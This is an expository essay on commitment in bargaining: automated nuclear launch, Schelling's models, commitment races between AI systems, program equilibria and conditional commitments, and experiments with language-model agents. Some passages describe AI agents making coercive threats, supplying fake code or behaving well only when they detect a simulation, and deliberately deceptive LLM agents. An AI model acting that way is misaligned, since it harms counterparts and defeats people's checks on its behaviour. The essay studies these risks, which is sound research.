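According to Jensen and colleagues, the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have pledged, in varying terms, to leave any decision to use nuclear weapons to people. These are all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest international agreements to limit automation further, since a state that thinks automatic launch would give its rivals leverage has a reason to want it too.

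The pledges are themselves hard to make credible, because satellites that can count missile silos can't show whether a launch program waits for human approval. A government that came to see an advantage in automation could change its software in secret, then reveal the change in a crisis, when the threat would be most useful. Pressure to automate already exists. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need an automated response system of its own, because new weapons leave leaders so little time to react.

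Machines can still shape a decision when a person has the final say. Models may write the assessments and propose the options that a leader sees. People also tend to trust computers too much under pressure, so the next officer in Petrov's position might accept a false warning.

The wording also matters, because a leader who switches on an automatic system has, in one sense, made a human decision to use nuclear weapons if certain conditions arise. To preserve the chance to stop, a rule would have to require another human decision after the warning comes in. Such a rule would still allow a system like Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, but would forbid the machine in their Estonian scenario.

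## Incompatible commitments and the race to commit first

An automatic threat works only if the other side is still free to give in. If both sides have bound themselves and no deal satisfies both commitments, they fail to agree, even though each would otherwise have accepted many of the deals it ruled out. This can happen even in a negotiation over the price of a house.

### The first firm offer wins

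Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows how much the buyer values the house, so won't believe a mere refusal to pay more. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, who will collect $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. At a price of $16,001, the house would now cost the buyer $21,001 in all. The buyer would rather walk away, so the seller has to take $16,000 or keep the house.

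The seller could use the same trick to hold out for $19,000, so it matters who does it first. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. If each side knows the other's limit, the first to make an offer with those words wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it.

Then Schelling has the two bargain by letter. The vow takes effect when its maker signs it, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before hearing from each other, in which case there is no sale. Being hard to reach becomes an advantage, because a vow can't deter someone who hasn't heard of it. The party who can be reached knows this and has to hold back to avoid a stalemate.

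Real negotiators have cruder versions of the vow. Union leaders who want $2 may persuade their members that anyone who settles for much less is incompetent. They then can't accept management's $1.60 without losing their posts. Schelling warns that such tactics can fix a position beyond what the other side can concede.

### Locking in 60 or 90

Suppose two agents have 100 to divide and would normally split it evenly. Each gets a device that can lock in a demand of 60, and has to decide whether to use it before seeing whether the other has.

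| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A locks in 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This game has the same structure as Chicken. If B locks with probability p, A gets 60(1 − p) on average by locking and 40p + 50(1 − p) by staying flexible. These are equal when p is 0.2, so in the symmetric equilibrium each agent locks 20% of the time, both lock 4% of the time, and each gets 48 on average. Without the device, each would get 50.

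For any demand d between 50 and 100, the same calculation gives a locking probability of (d − 50)/50 and an expected payoff of d(100 − d)/50.

| Demand | Chance that each locks | Chance of collision | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 64% | 18 |

A commitment device that supports larger demands does more damage because an agent gains more if it is the only one to lock in its demand. An agent that gives way is also left with so little that it has little to lose by risking locking in a demand too.

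The game has two other equilibria, in which one agent locks and the other gives way. The agents waste nothing in these, but each wants to be the one that locks, so they need a way to decide who does. With a demand of 90, the agent that gives way gets 10. It would do better in the symmetric equilibrium, where it expects 18, even though the two agents together lose 64 of the 100 on average.

### When bargainers choose their own demands

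Vincent Crawford's 1982 paper was the first to analyse Schelling's argument with formal game theory. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives a slightly simpler version of Crawford's model. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than is available, each bargainer privately learns its penalty for backing down, which is prohibitive with probability q and zero otherwise. Each then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered, and if both stick, neither gets anything.

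Dutta proves that for any q between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the talks fail with probability q<sup>2</sup>. If q is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of failure.

An even split isn't stable, as an example with q at 0.2 shows. Suppose B demands 50 out of 100, A considers demanding 60, and each has a one-in-five chance of being stuck with its demand. If B is free to back down, it will, because accepting gets it at least 40, while holding out gets it 50 only when A backs down, which averages at most 40. So if A is stuck, it gets 60 when B is free and nothing when B is stuck, for an average of 48. If A is free, it does better to back down too. It then gets 50 when B is stuck and 55 when both are free, because they split the remaining 10, for an average of 54. Overall, A expects 52.8, more than the 50 it would get by demanding half.

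Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007, published 2008) present a starker model. Bargainers can try to bind themselves at a small cost before talks begin, and the chance of success doesn't depend on how much they demand. If attempts always succeed, one side gets everything in every equilibrium where neither side randomises. Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that the two sides can't reach an efficient compromise, and that the only alternative to costly conflict is for one side to dominate the other.

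Less reliable commitment devices make this worse. If attempts to commit sometimes fail, both sides demand everything, and the talks collapse whenever both attempts succeed. Miettinen and Perea (2010) explain why in a draft of *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*. A bargainer may as well stay flexible and avoid the cost of committing if the rival's commitment is certain to hold. But if that commitment might fail, even with a small probability, it is worth trying to commit in the hope of being the only one who succeeds.

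Suppose two bargainers are dividing 100, and each can try to commit to demanding all of it. Each attempt works 90% of the time, and if neither bargainer is committed, they split the 100 evenly. Against a rival that tries to commit, a bargainer that stays flexible gets 50 only in the 10% of cases where the rival's attempt fails, an average of 5. A bargainer that also tries gets 100 in the 9% of cases where only its own attempt works and 50 in the 1% where both fail, an average of 9.5. So both try, the talks collapse 81% of the time, and each expects 9.5 instead of 50. If attempts worked only half the time, the talks would collapse 25% of the time and each would expect 37.5. In this model, research that made a poor commitment device fairly reliable would leave both parties much worse off, unless it made the device perfect.

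### How far the models apply

Dutta's paper also shows that failure can disappear under different assumptions. In this version, the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly after making their demands. Talks then never fail if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough. Large demands backfire because someone who demands 90 leaves the rival only 10 for conceding, so even a small cost of backing down will keep the rival from conceding.

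This suits politics, where the public often makes visible what each side would lose by backing down. When the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government took incompatible positions on an anti-corruption bill, large crowds rallied to Hazare, who would have lost credibility with them by retreating. The government had less to lose and backed down. A locked program seems closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, since the chance that it will run as written doesn't depend on the size of the demand.

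Adding parties can make the problem worse. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when everyone has to approve a deal, an inefficient equilibrium always exists. Efficient equilibria also exist, but only if the group is small enough and commitments are likely enough to bind. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because a majority can leave out anyone who demands too much.

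People have done better with commitment than these models suggest. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of participants bargained over 12 euros. One proposed a split, and the other set the smallest share they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In some games, only the responder could first irrevocably commit to a minimum share. In others, both players could do so at the same time. In either case, a purely selfish responder should have locked in 10 euros, and a selfish proposer should have given in. Instead, players who could commit locked in about half.

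In the later rounds, pairs who could commit lost almost no money, while those who couldn't kept losing money when responders rejected low offers. The ability to commit therefore made agreement more likely. But 12 euros has an obvious fair split, and commitments in this experiment never failed, so nobody could gamble on one failing.

### The commitment races problem

AI systems may not share a sense of what is fair. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) raises a concern about advanced systems that judge every action only by its expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and will themselves give in to a credible threat unless they fear for their reputation. Whoever commits first can largely control the others, so each agent wants to commit as soon as possible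 and risks doing so before it knows enough to commit well.

Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that each decide, after thinking briefly about game theory, to punish severely anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution allows. Both are standard rules for fair division. Years later the systems meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

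Both rules are reasonable, but they can give very different results. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, here two thirds, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the second rule and B to the first, their demands add up to about 117 units, and each thinks the other is trying to force an unfair split.

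In these races, who moves first depends on who learns about whom, not on clock time. An agent that works out what its rival has committed to before settling its own policy has moved second, even if it started years earlier. An agent can therefore lose simply by thinking carefully about its rival, which gives it a reason to commit before doing that thinking.

Timing still matters when agents cannot check each other immediately. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each create a successor locked into demanding 60% of some resource. If verifying this commitment takes time, both systems may commit before either learns that the other has, like Schelling's two letter writers.

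The risk that both systems lock depends on how long verification takes relative to the likely gap between their decisions. Suppose each system becomes ready to lock at a random moment in the same 100 days, and locks at once unless it has already verified the other's lock. If verification takes five days, the chance that both lock is 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or about 10%. If racing shortens the 100 days to ten, the chance rises to 1 − 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or 75%. Verification would then have to take half a day to bring the risk back to about 10%.

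### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

One objection is that highly capable agents wouldn't need to rush. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that an agent's main deadline is the moment when it reads the other side's commitment. Until then, it can think for as long as it likes about what to demand. According to the post, before reading the other side's commitment, the agent should commit to a demand that is likely to be compatible with it. The post also proposes penalties that grow with the overlap between the demands, so that a slightly excessive demand wouldn't ruin everyone.

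The post is mainly about agents so far apart that they can only simulate each other, and such agents may well have plenty of time. But refusing to look at what the other side has done is the same tactic as being out of reach of the mail. If both sides refuse, neither has to hurry, but they again face the game with demands of 60 or 90, in which each must choose without seeing the other's choice.

Within days, the post's author also found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. An agent might add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rival that locked itself in before the rival could have known about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception can't have encouraged that rival to lock itself in. But if many agents reason this way, locking in early and thoughtlessly becomes advantageous again. The author also came to doubt that an agent could always avoid imagining its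 rival accurately enough to be influenced by it.

Another objection is that people seldom make devastating threats or fight ruinous battles, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo replies that people can't summon lifelong resolve at will, whereas an AI system may be able to alter its own code. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputations. And people do sometimes make such threats and fight such battles, especially where there is no government to stop them. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is big, but thinks the stakes justify more work on it.

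Agents might also escape this problem by making their commitments depend on each other's. If A could read B's commitment before A's own took effect, A could avoid a conflict. But a rule such as "demand 60 unless the other agent has already committed, and then accept 40" rewards B for committing first. If both agents use that rule, they still have to settle whose commitment counts as first. A rule that responds only to fair commitments avoids rewarding aggression, but then both agents need the same idea of fairness. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that even advanced AI systems might not agree on one.

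### Acting as if already committed

Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed decision theories that seem to make commitment devices unnecessary. An "updateless" agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its present situation, even when breaking that policy would now benefit it. It therefore acts as though it had made the right commitments long ago, without a device to bind it. For example, it might refuse to pay a blackmailer because a general policy of refusing gives blackmailers no reason to approach it.

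This doesn't end the race, because which policy looked best depends on what the agent expected others to do. In the game with a demand of 60, suppose an agent starts out believing that one rival in ten will demand 60 whatever happens. It expects 54 from always demanding 60 and 49 from staying flexible, so it adopts the policy of always demanding 60 and keeps to it even after learning that the rival it faces has committed to 60. Two agents that start with this belief both get nothing. An agent that chose after seeing its rival's commitment would at least have got 40.

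Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a large bundle of commitments at once. A real agent can't work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think before it fixes its policy. The longer it thinks about its rivals, the more its policy may become a response to theirs, so the pressure to commit early remains.

Such agents have one good defence, which is to refuse unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. Against a locked demand of 60, refusing just over one time in six brings the rival's average below the 50 it would get from an even split. Against a demand of 90, the agent would have to refuse just over four times in nine. A commenter on the 2025 post argues that these refusals punish the decision to lock, even though the locked agent can no longer change course. If rivals foresee the refusals, they have no reason to lock.

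The defence works only against rivals that can predict it and respond to it. Against a rival that committed without predicting anything, the agent gives up the 40 or the 10. The defence also requires both sides to recognise the same split as fair. In the computing example they don't, so A and B would each keep refusing demands that the other sincerely considers fair.

### Where races are likely

AI agents trading with each other usually have little reason to race to commit first. A buyer who can go to another shop won't pay much above the market price, however firmly one seller has committed to its demand, so the seller gains little by committing first. The gain is large when a few parties are dividing something that none of them can get elsewhere and failing to reach a deal would be disastrous. A treaty between rival powers might be an example.

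How long a commitment lasts also matters a lot. In the published version of their paper, Miettinen and Perea (2015) study bargainers whose commitments expire after each round of offers. They agree immediately, although the one who responds to the first offer gets the larger share. If commitments last but end at random times, as in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), the result is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give way. In Dutta's later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023), bargainers can back down, but the penalty rises with the amount they concede. They agree at once if they would never stick to a plan that both wanted to renegotiate, but otherwise they may open with extreme demands and soften them slowly. Delay is wasteful, but usually less so than a permanent deadlock. A clause that withdrew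 both demands when they were incompatible might do better still.

Governments usually bind themselves slowly and in public, by passing laws or rousing voters, so a rival can see a commitment forming and respond before it is final. An AI system might bind a successor in seconds, while its rival would need much longer to inspect the result, so two systems could make incompatible commitments before either saw the other's. Quicker inspection would make this less common, but it would also make committing first more valuable, because the first to commit could be sure that the other would see the commitment in time to give way. Agents would then have more reason to commit before they understood what was at stake.

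So far the evidence for races between AI systems is theoretical. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. Such tests could show whether models tend to commit too early, but they would be weaker evidence of how a model would act against a rival that could commit first.

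## Conditional commitments and whether they separate cooperation from coercion

Agents that commit to demands without considering each other's commitments can end up with nothing. If each agent could make its commitment depend on what the other did or had committed to, it could promise to cooperate with cooperative partners and still protect itself from uncooperative ones. The ability to make only conditional commitments might then support bargains much more than coercion.

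### Conditions on acts and on commitments

A commitment that depends on another's act works best when that act comes first. A shop can promise to match a competitor's price once the competitor has posted one. If both sides move at the same time, their conditions may contradict each other. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Similarly, if one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma commits to match the other's move and the other commits to play the opposite of the first player's move, no pair of moves satisfies both commitments.

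Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each commitment depend on the other's commitment rather than on the resulting act. Each shop's advertisement would then have to specify a price for every advertisement the other might place. They also give the example of a divorce in which each spouse hires a lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other but fight tough lawyers, who always fight. The lawyers know each other's type, so two spouses who hire flexible lawyers will settle, and neither could do better by hiring a tough one.

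A commitment of this kind can respond to what the other side *would* do, even if the occasion never arises. An agent could reward a partner for being willing to return favours, or punish someone for resolving never to pay extortion.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how software could make such commitments in a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players play only once:

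1. Each player writes a program, without seeing the other's, and submits it to a computer.
2. The computer lets each program read the text of both programs.
3. Each program chooses a move, and the players receive the usual payoffs.

Suppose both players submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The players don't have to trust each other as long as they trust the computer to run what they submitted.

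This program is very brittle because it compares the programs' text rather than their behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that an extra comment in one program's code would make the two defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, add that two communities could each write their own version of the program and then defect against each other, even though both wanted to cooperate.

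*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) proposes one repair, which is to let programs prove things about each other. A cautious program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program can cooperate, even though each needs a proof that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both copies cooperate". If a short proof of it existed, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, and the system can establish this from their code. The statement is therefore provable, and both copies will find the proof if the maximum length is large enough.

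Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used proof-checking software to establish how such programs fare against others. The cautious program cooperates with one that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. It also exploits a trusting program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. This is because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. Since the cautious program never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

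Proofs work well for programs of a few lines, but Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove much about what a large neural network will do. They favour programs that simulate each other, building on Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). A program of this type cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability, say 10%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but the 10% chance ends the chain after ten runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it.

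Small differences in code no longer matter, because the program responds only to the other program's behaviour. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates one time in ten and gets 0.9 on average. The defector averages 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

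### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues asked which outcomes conditional commitments can support. Let u<sub>i</sub> be player i's payoff, and let v<sub>i</sub> be what player i can still get when the other player, j, does its worst:

v<sub>i</sub> = min<sub>σ<sub>j</sub></sub> max<sub>σ<sub>i</sub></sub> u<sub>i</sub>(σ<sub>i</sub>, σ<sub>j</sub>),

where σ<sub>i</sub> and σ<sub>j</sub> are the players' strategies, which may involve chance. Their theorem covers every two-player game with a finite number of moves. It states that there is a set of commitment devices such that, for any lottery γ over the game's outcomes with

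u<sub>1</sub>(γ) ≥ v<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub>(γ) ≥ v<sub>2</sub>,

some equilibrium between the devices gives the players exactly those payoffs. In other words, conditional commitments can support any feasible deal that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself. Game theorists call results of this form folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games.

In the proof, each player submits three things: a proposed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the proposed lotteries match, the device adds the two numbers, drops any whole part, and uses what remains to draw an outcome from the agreed lottery. If either player picks their number at random, the other can't bias the draw. If the proposed lotteries differ, both players make their fallback moves, each chosen to hurt the other player as much as possible.

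The shared draw helps when the players do best by letting chance pick one winner. Suppose two rivals get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that one gets 10 and the other gets nothing. A shared coin toss to decide who gives way earns each of them 5 on average. If they randomise separately, as in Tennenholtz's version of the theorem, they can't both average more than 3.125.

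Kalai and colleagues call the devices voluntary because any player may play the game without one. But a player who declines to commit can still face the harshest response available through the other side's device.

### The 45% deal

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1, so the theorem covers every deal that gives both players at least 1. Mutual cooperation is one such deal. But Row could instead demand that Column always cooperate while Row defects 45% of the time. To enforce this, Row could submit a program that defects 45% of the time if Column's program always cooperates, and defects every time if Column's program does anything else.

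Column gets 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 by accepting and at most 1 by refusing, so Row could have demanded slightly more. Row gets 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 = 2.45 if Column accepts. Column can protect itself from anything worse with a program that cooperates on exactly these terms and defects otherwise. Neither side can then gain by switching.

| How often Row defects | Column gets | Row gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
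| Never | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 45% | 1.1 | 2.45 | 3.55 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Conditional commitments can support the deal in every row of this table, and the same deals with the players' roles reversed. Using more robust programs doesn't narrow the range of deals much. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs can support any feasible deal that gives each player *more* than it can guarantee itself, provided that all the programs can read the same random numbers. The 45% deal gives each player more than that.

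Row's demand is harsh, but it isn't a threat in Schelling's sense, because Row would have defected anyway without a deal. The theorem also covers real threats. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that would wipe out Bob's savings and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Without a commitment, she would have no reason to press it, and Bob would keep everything. But the theorem's baseline is the worst that Alice *could* do, which would leave Bob with nothing, so it supports the $1,000 payment and any other up to the whole $10,000. Alice needs only a program that presses the button unless Bob's program pays.

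The theorem equally supports an outcome in which Bob pays nothing. If Bob's program never pays, no matter what Alice submits, Alice does best to leave the button alone. If Bob submits that program and Alice submits one that presses the button unless he pays, she loses $500 and he loses everything. Conditional commitments solve the problem of trust, but the two sides still have to settle on one of many possible deals, and each has a reason to commit first to the one it prefers.

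### Filters on the content of commitments

If making commitments conditional isn't enough to separate cooperation from coercion, a designer could also restrict the outcomes they can lead to. Kalai and colleagues suggest looking for sets of devices that produce only efficient outcomes, or only "fair" ones. Requiring efficiency wouldn't rule out the 45% deal, since Column can get more than 1.1 only if Row gets less than 2.45. A fairness rule would exclude it, but the designer would have to choose a definition of fairness that both sides accept.

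**Punishing only by returning to the no-deal baseline.** This rule allows a device to respond to a refusal only with the move its owner would have made without any commitment. Alice would not have pressed the button without a commitment, so her program breaks the rule. Programs that sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma satisfy it because they punish by defecting, which both players would have done anyway. Row's 45% program satisfies it for the same reason.

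The rule also blocks some arrangements that look like cooperation. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which players 2 and 3 can each either give all three players 3 or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other, but gains nothing by doing so. Without commitments, players 2 and 3 keep their 8 and player 1 gets nothing. If both share, everyone gets 6, and the total rises from 16 to 18. The threat of punishment makes sharing stable. If player 2 stops sharing, player 3 can stop too, and player 1 can take 3 from player 2, who ends up with 5 instead of 6.

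Cooper and colleagues treat sharing as the cooperative outcome, yet players 2 and 3 would both be better off if nobody could commit. If they were factories that could clean up a river for the town downstream, the punishment might look like regulation to the town and extortion to the factories. Under the rule, a player that kept its 8 would face no penalty that took it below the baseline, so sharing would collapse.

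**Forbidding threats worse than the baseline.** A designer could instead forbid commitments that would give the other side less than the baseline. This rule also covers unconditional commitments, such as throwing away the steering wheel in Chicken. It allows punishments milder than a full return to the baseline, such as the simulating program cooperating with a defector one time in ten. But it still allows the 45% deal, since Column gets at least 1 either way.

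A strict floor would block much ordinary business. If a shop would have let a customer haggle down to $450, committing to a fixed price of $500 leaves that customer worse off. The floor would also forbid the declining state's threat to fight later, and in some cases that threat gives the declining state a reason not to attack now.

**Refusing to reward threats.** This restriction applies to the possible victim, whose program never concedes more because of a threat. If Alice can read Bob's program before she commits, she gains nothing by threatening him. The same policy works against hard bargains. Column gives up only 0.1 by refusing the 45% deal, while Row ends up with 1 instead of 2.45. Refusing just over 31% of the time is enough to bring Row's average below the 2 that Row would get from mutual cooperation.

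This policy also has drawbacks. If Alice commits without reading Bob's program, Bob loses everything. Players 2 and 3 could adopt the same policy to keep their 8, and someone who cheats could call the penalty in an ordinary contract a threat. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists open problems, including how far a commitment not to give in can counter extortion, and what the best strategy is when the agents can read each other's source code.

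Enforcing the two rules about the baseline requires someone to control which commitment devices agents can use. In Tennenholtz's model, the programming language determines which programs are possible, and Kalai and colleagues imagine a newspaper that rejects advertisements with no definite meaning. A platform for AI agents could similarly accept only programs built from approved templates. It couldn't accept arbitrary programs and check them all, because Rice's theorem in computer science implies that no general procedure can always determine from a program's text how it will behave. The platform would also need to know the parties' payoffs and the baseline. Even then, an agent that wanted to make threats could go elsewhere.

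Refusing to reward threats requires no such authority, since each possible victim can do it alone. But the victim has to make its refusal credible, which requires the ability to commit. Withholding that ability from everyone would leave Bob less able to resist threats Alice could still make by other means.

### What simulating another agent requires

All these programs assume that agents can find out what others will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when only one side can do this, and has to pay for it. In its example, Alice could let a company's AI invest her $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it cheats, the company takes all $150,000. She expects it to cheat, so she keeps her money in the bank.

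Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. In the better of the two kinds of equilibrium, she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking, and the company instructs the AI to cheat 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If simulation cost $1,000, she would simulate just as often, but the AI would cheat only 1% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that sufficiently cheap simulation can make both sides better off whenever lack of trust in the simulated agent is the only obstacle to cooperation.

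In other games, simulation works like a commitment device for the agent being simulated. If simulation is free and the simulator gets even a small reward for using it, the simulator will always simulate. The simulated agent can then choose its move knowing that the simulator will see it and adapt. In Chicken, the simulated agent stands firm and the simulator yields. Kovařík and colleagues find the same pattern in the Threat Game, a model of extortion. Simulation eliminates the equilibrium that favours the simulator, so it can enable threats that would not have worked before. An extortionist whose code is easy to read can make credible threats without a bond or other commitment device. A victim who has resolved never to pay benefits from being readable in the same way.

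These results assume that the simulator always makes its best reply to what it sees. This excludes simulators that would refuse an unfair demand on principle, so the model probably overstates how well such threats would work.

Simulation can also hurt both sides. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two partners whose joint business would earn each 100. One partner protects the profits with a password. If the other can learn the password by simulating how it was chosen, they can steal the money, so the partnership never begins.

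The first model assumes that a simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do, including the result of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) proves that simulation may no longer help both sides if it reveals only the probabilities. The investment example suggests why. Alice would gain nothing on average if the AI cheated one time in five, so the company could keep the rate just below that and take nearly all the benefit, much as Row does in the 45% deal. If simulation cost her anything, Alice would probably keep her money in the bank.

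Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues note that an agent that wants others to trust it could make itself easier to read or pay part of the cost of simulating it. But others still need to know that the code they read is the code that will run. The agent might supply fake code, change it afterwards, or behave well only when it recognises that it is in a simulation. Duclaux and colleagues show that if both players can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the other side but makes a different move, conditional commitments support only the outcomes that were stable without them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

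Partial information can be enough for cooperation, though. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs blurred information about their opponents, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). They simulated populations in which the better-scoring programs spread. When programs required 80% confidence that they were facing an opponent they would cooperate with, every population ended in mutual defection at an information level of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with complete information. None of the eight offered an unequal split like Row's, so the experiment can't show whether transparency also supports extortion.

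### Language models as authors of programs

Until recently, people had to write these programs by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write them. They showed twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models were significantly worse at judging programs that involved chance, and chance is what obscures the terms of Row's program.

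Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each copy saw its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. Some copies had instructions to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often and made most of the feints, but they did not do much better than the agents they faced.

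The researchers then calculated which type would spread if higher-scoring agents became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either a population of honest cooperators or a population of deceivers could last. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over.

These programs made little lasting use of conditions on the other side's commitment. They examined the opponent's code most in the first of ten rounds of programming, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models soon settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond only to what the opponent has done. This was possible because each program played ten moves in a row, whereas a single-move game would have given it no past moves to respond to.

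Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, went further and had a model repeatedly rewrite its program as the best reply to the other side's code. This worked in several coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task, where the players' interests largely coincide. But looking for the best reply could be a weakness against Row's program. The best reply there is to accept the 45% deal, because 1.1 is more than 1, and an extortionist who knew the other side always looked for the best reply could write its demand accordingly.

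## Commitments that can be withdrawn or renegotiated

An agent that commits in advance may choose the wrong terms, either because it misjudges what the other side will accept or because its circumstances later change. If it can never withdraw, such a mistake can end in a deadlock or a war that nobody wanted. But if it can withdraw freely, others have no reason to rely on its promises or fear its threats. Between these extremes, a commitment can allow withdrawal with a penalty, after notice, when a stated event occurs, when a human intervenes, or when the other party agrees.

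### Paying to leave

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) studies contracts negotiated by software agents. Each contract sets a penalty for each side, and either side can withdraw at any time by paying its penalty to the other.

Suppose a seller has accepted 10 for goods that cost 6 to supply and are worth 15 to the buyer. Before delivery, there is a one-in-four chance that another customer will offer 30 for them. If the seller can't withdraw, it gains 4 and the buyer gains 5. If it can withdraw by returning the 10 and paying the buyer a penalty of 8, it will take the better offer and gain 30 − 6 − 8 = 16, while the buyer gains 8. On average, the seller then gains 7 and the buyer 5.75, so both are better off.

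Sandholm and Lesser prove that letting each side leave a contract by paying a penalty can raise both sides' expected payoffs, and can allow deals that at least one side would refuse if it could never leave. But if both sides have found better offers, each may wait for the other to leave first and pay the penalty, and they may end up keeping a contract that neither wants.

A contract could instead list the events that end it, but Sandholm and Lesser see three problems with this. An agent's owner may not foresee the relevant events, or may find them too laborious to program. The number of combinations of events grows very quickly. And if only one side can observe an event, that side may lie about it. A penalty avoids these problems because the side that leaves doesn't have to justify itself.

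Requiring notice before withdrawal gives the other side time to find another partner, but doesn't compensate it. Requiring mutual consent lets the parties undo a mistake that hurts them both, but an agent whose own plans have changed has to offer the other something in return for its agreement.

### How the cost of backing down affects demands

The penalty for withdrawing a commitment also affects what agents initially demand. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), two bargainers each announce the share they want and can later accept less at a penalty. In the model, a bargainer gets a larger share if their penalty rises more steeply with the size of the concession.

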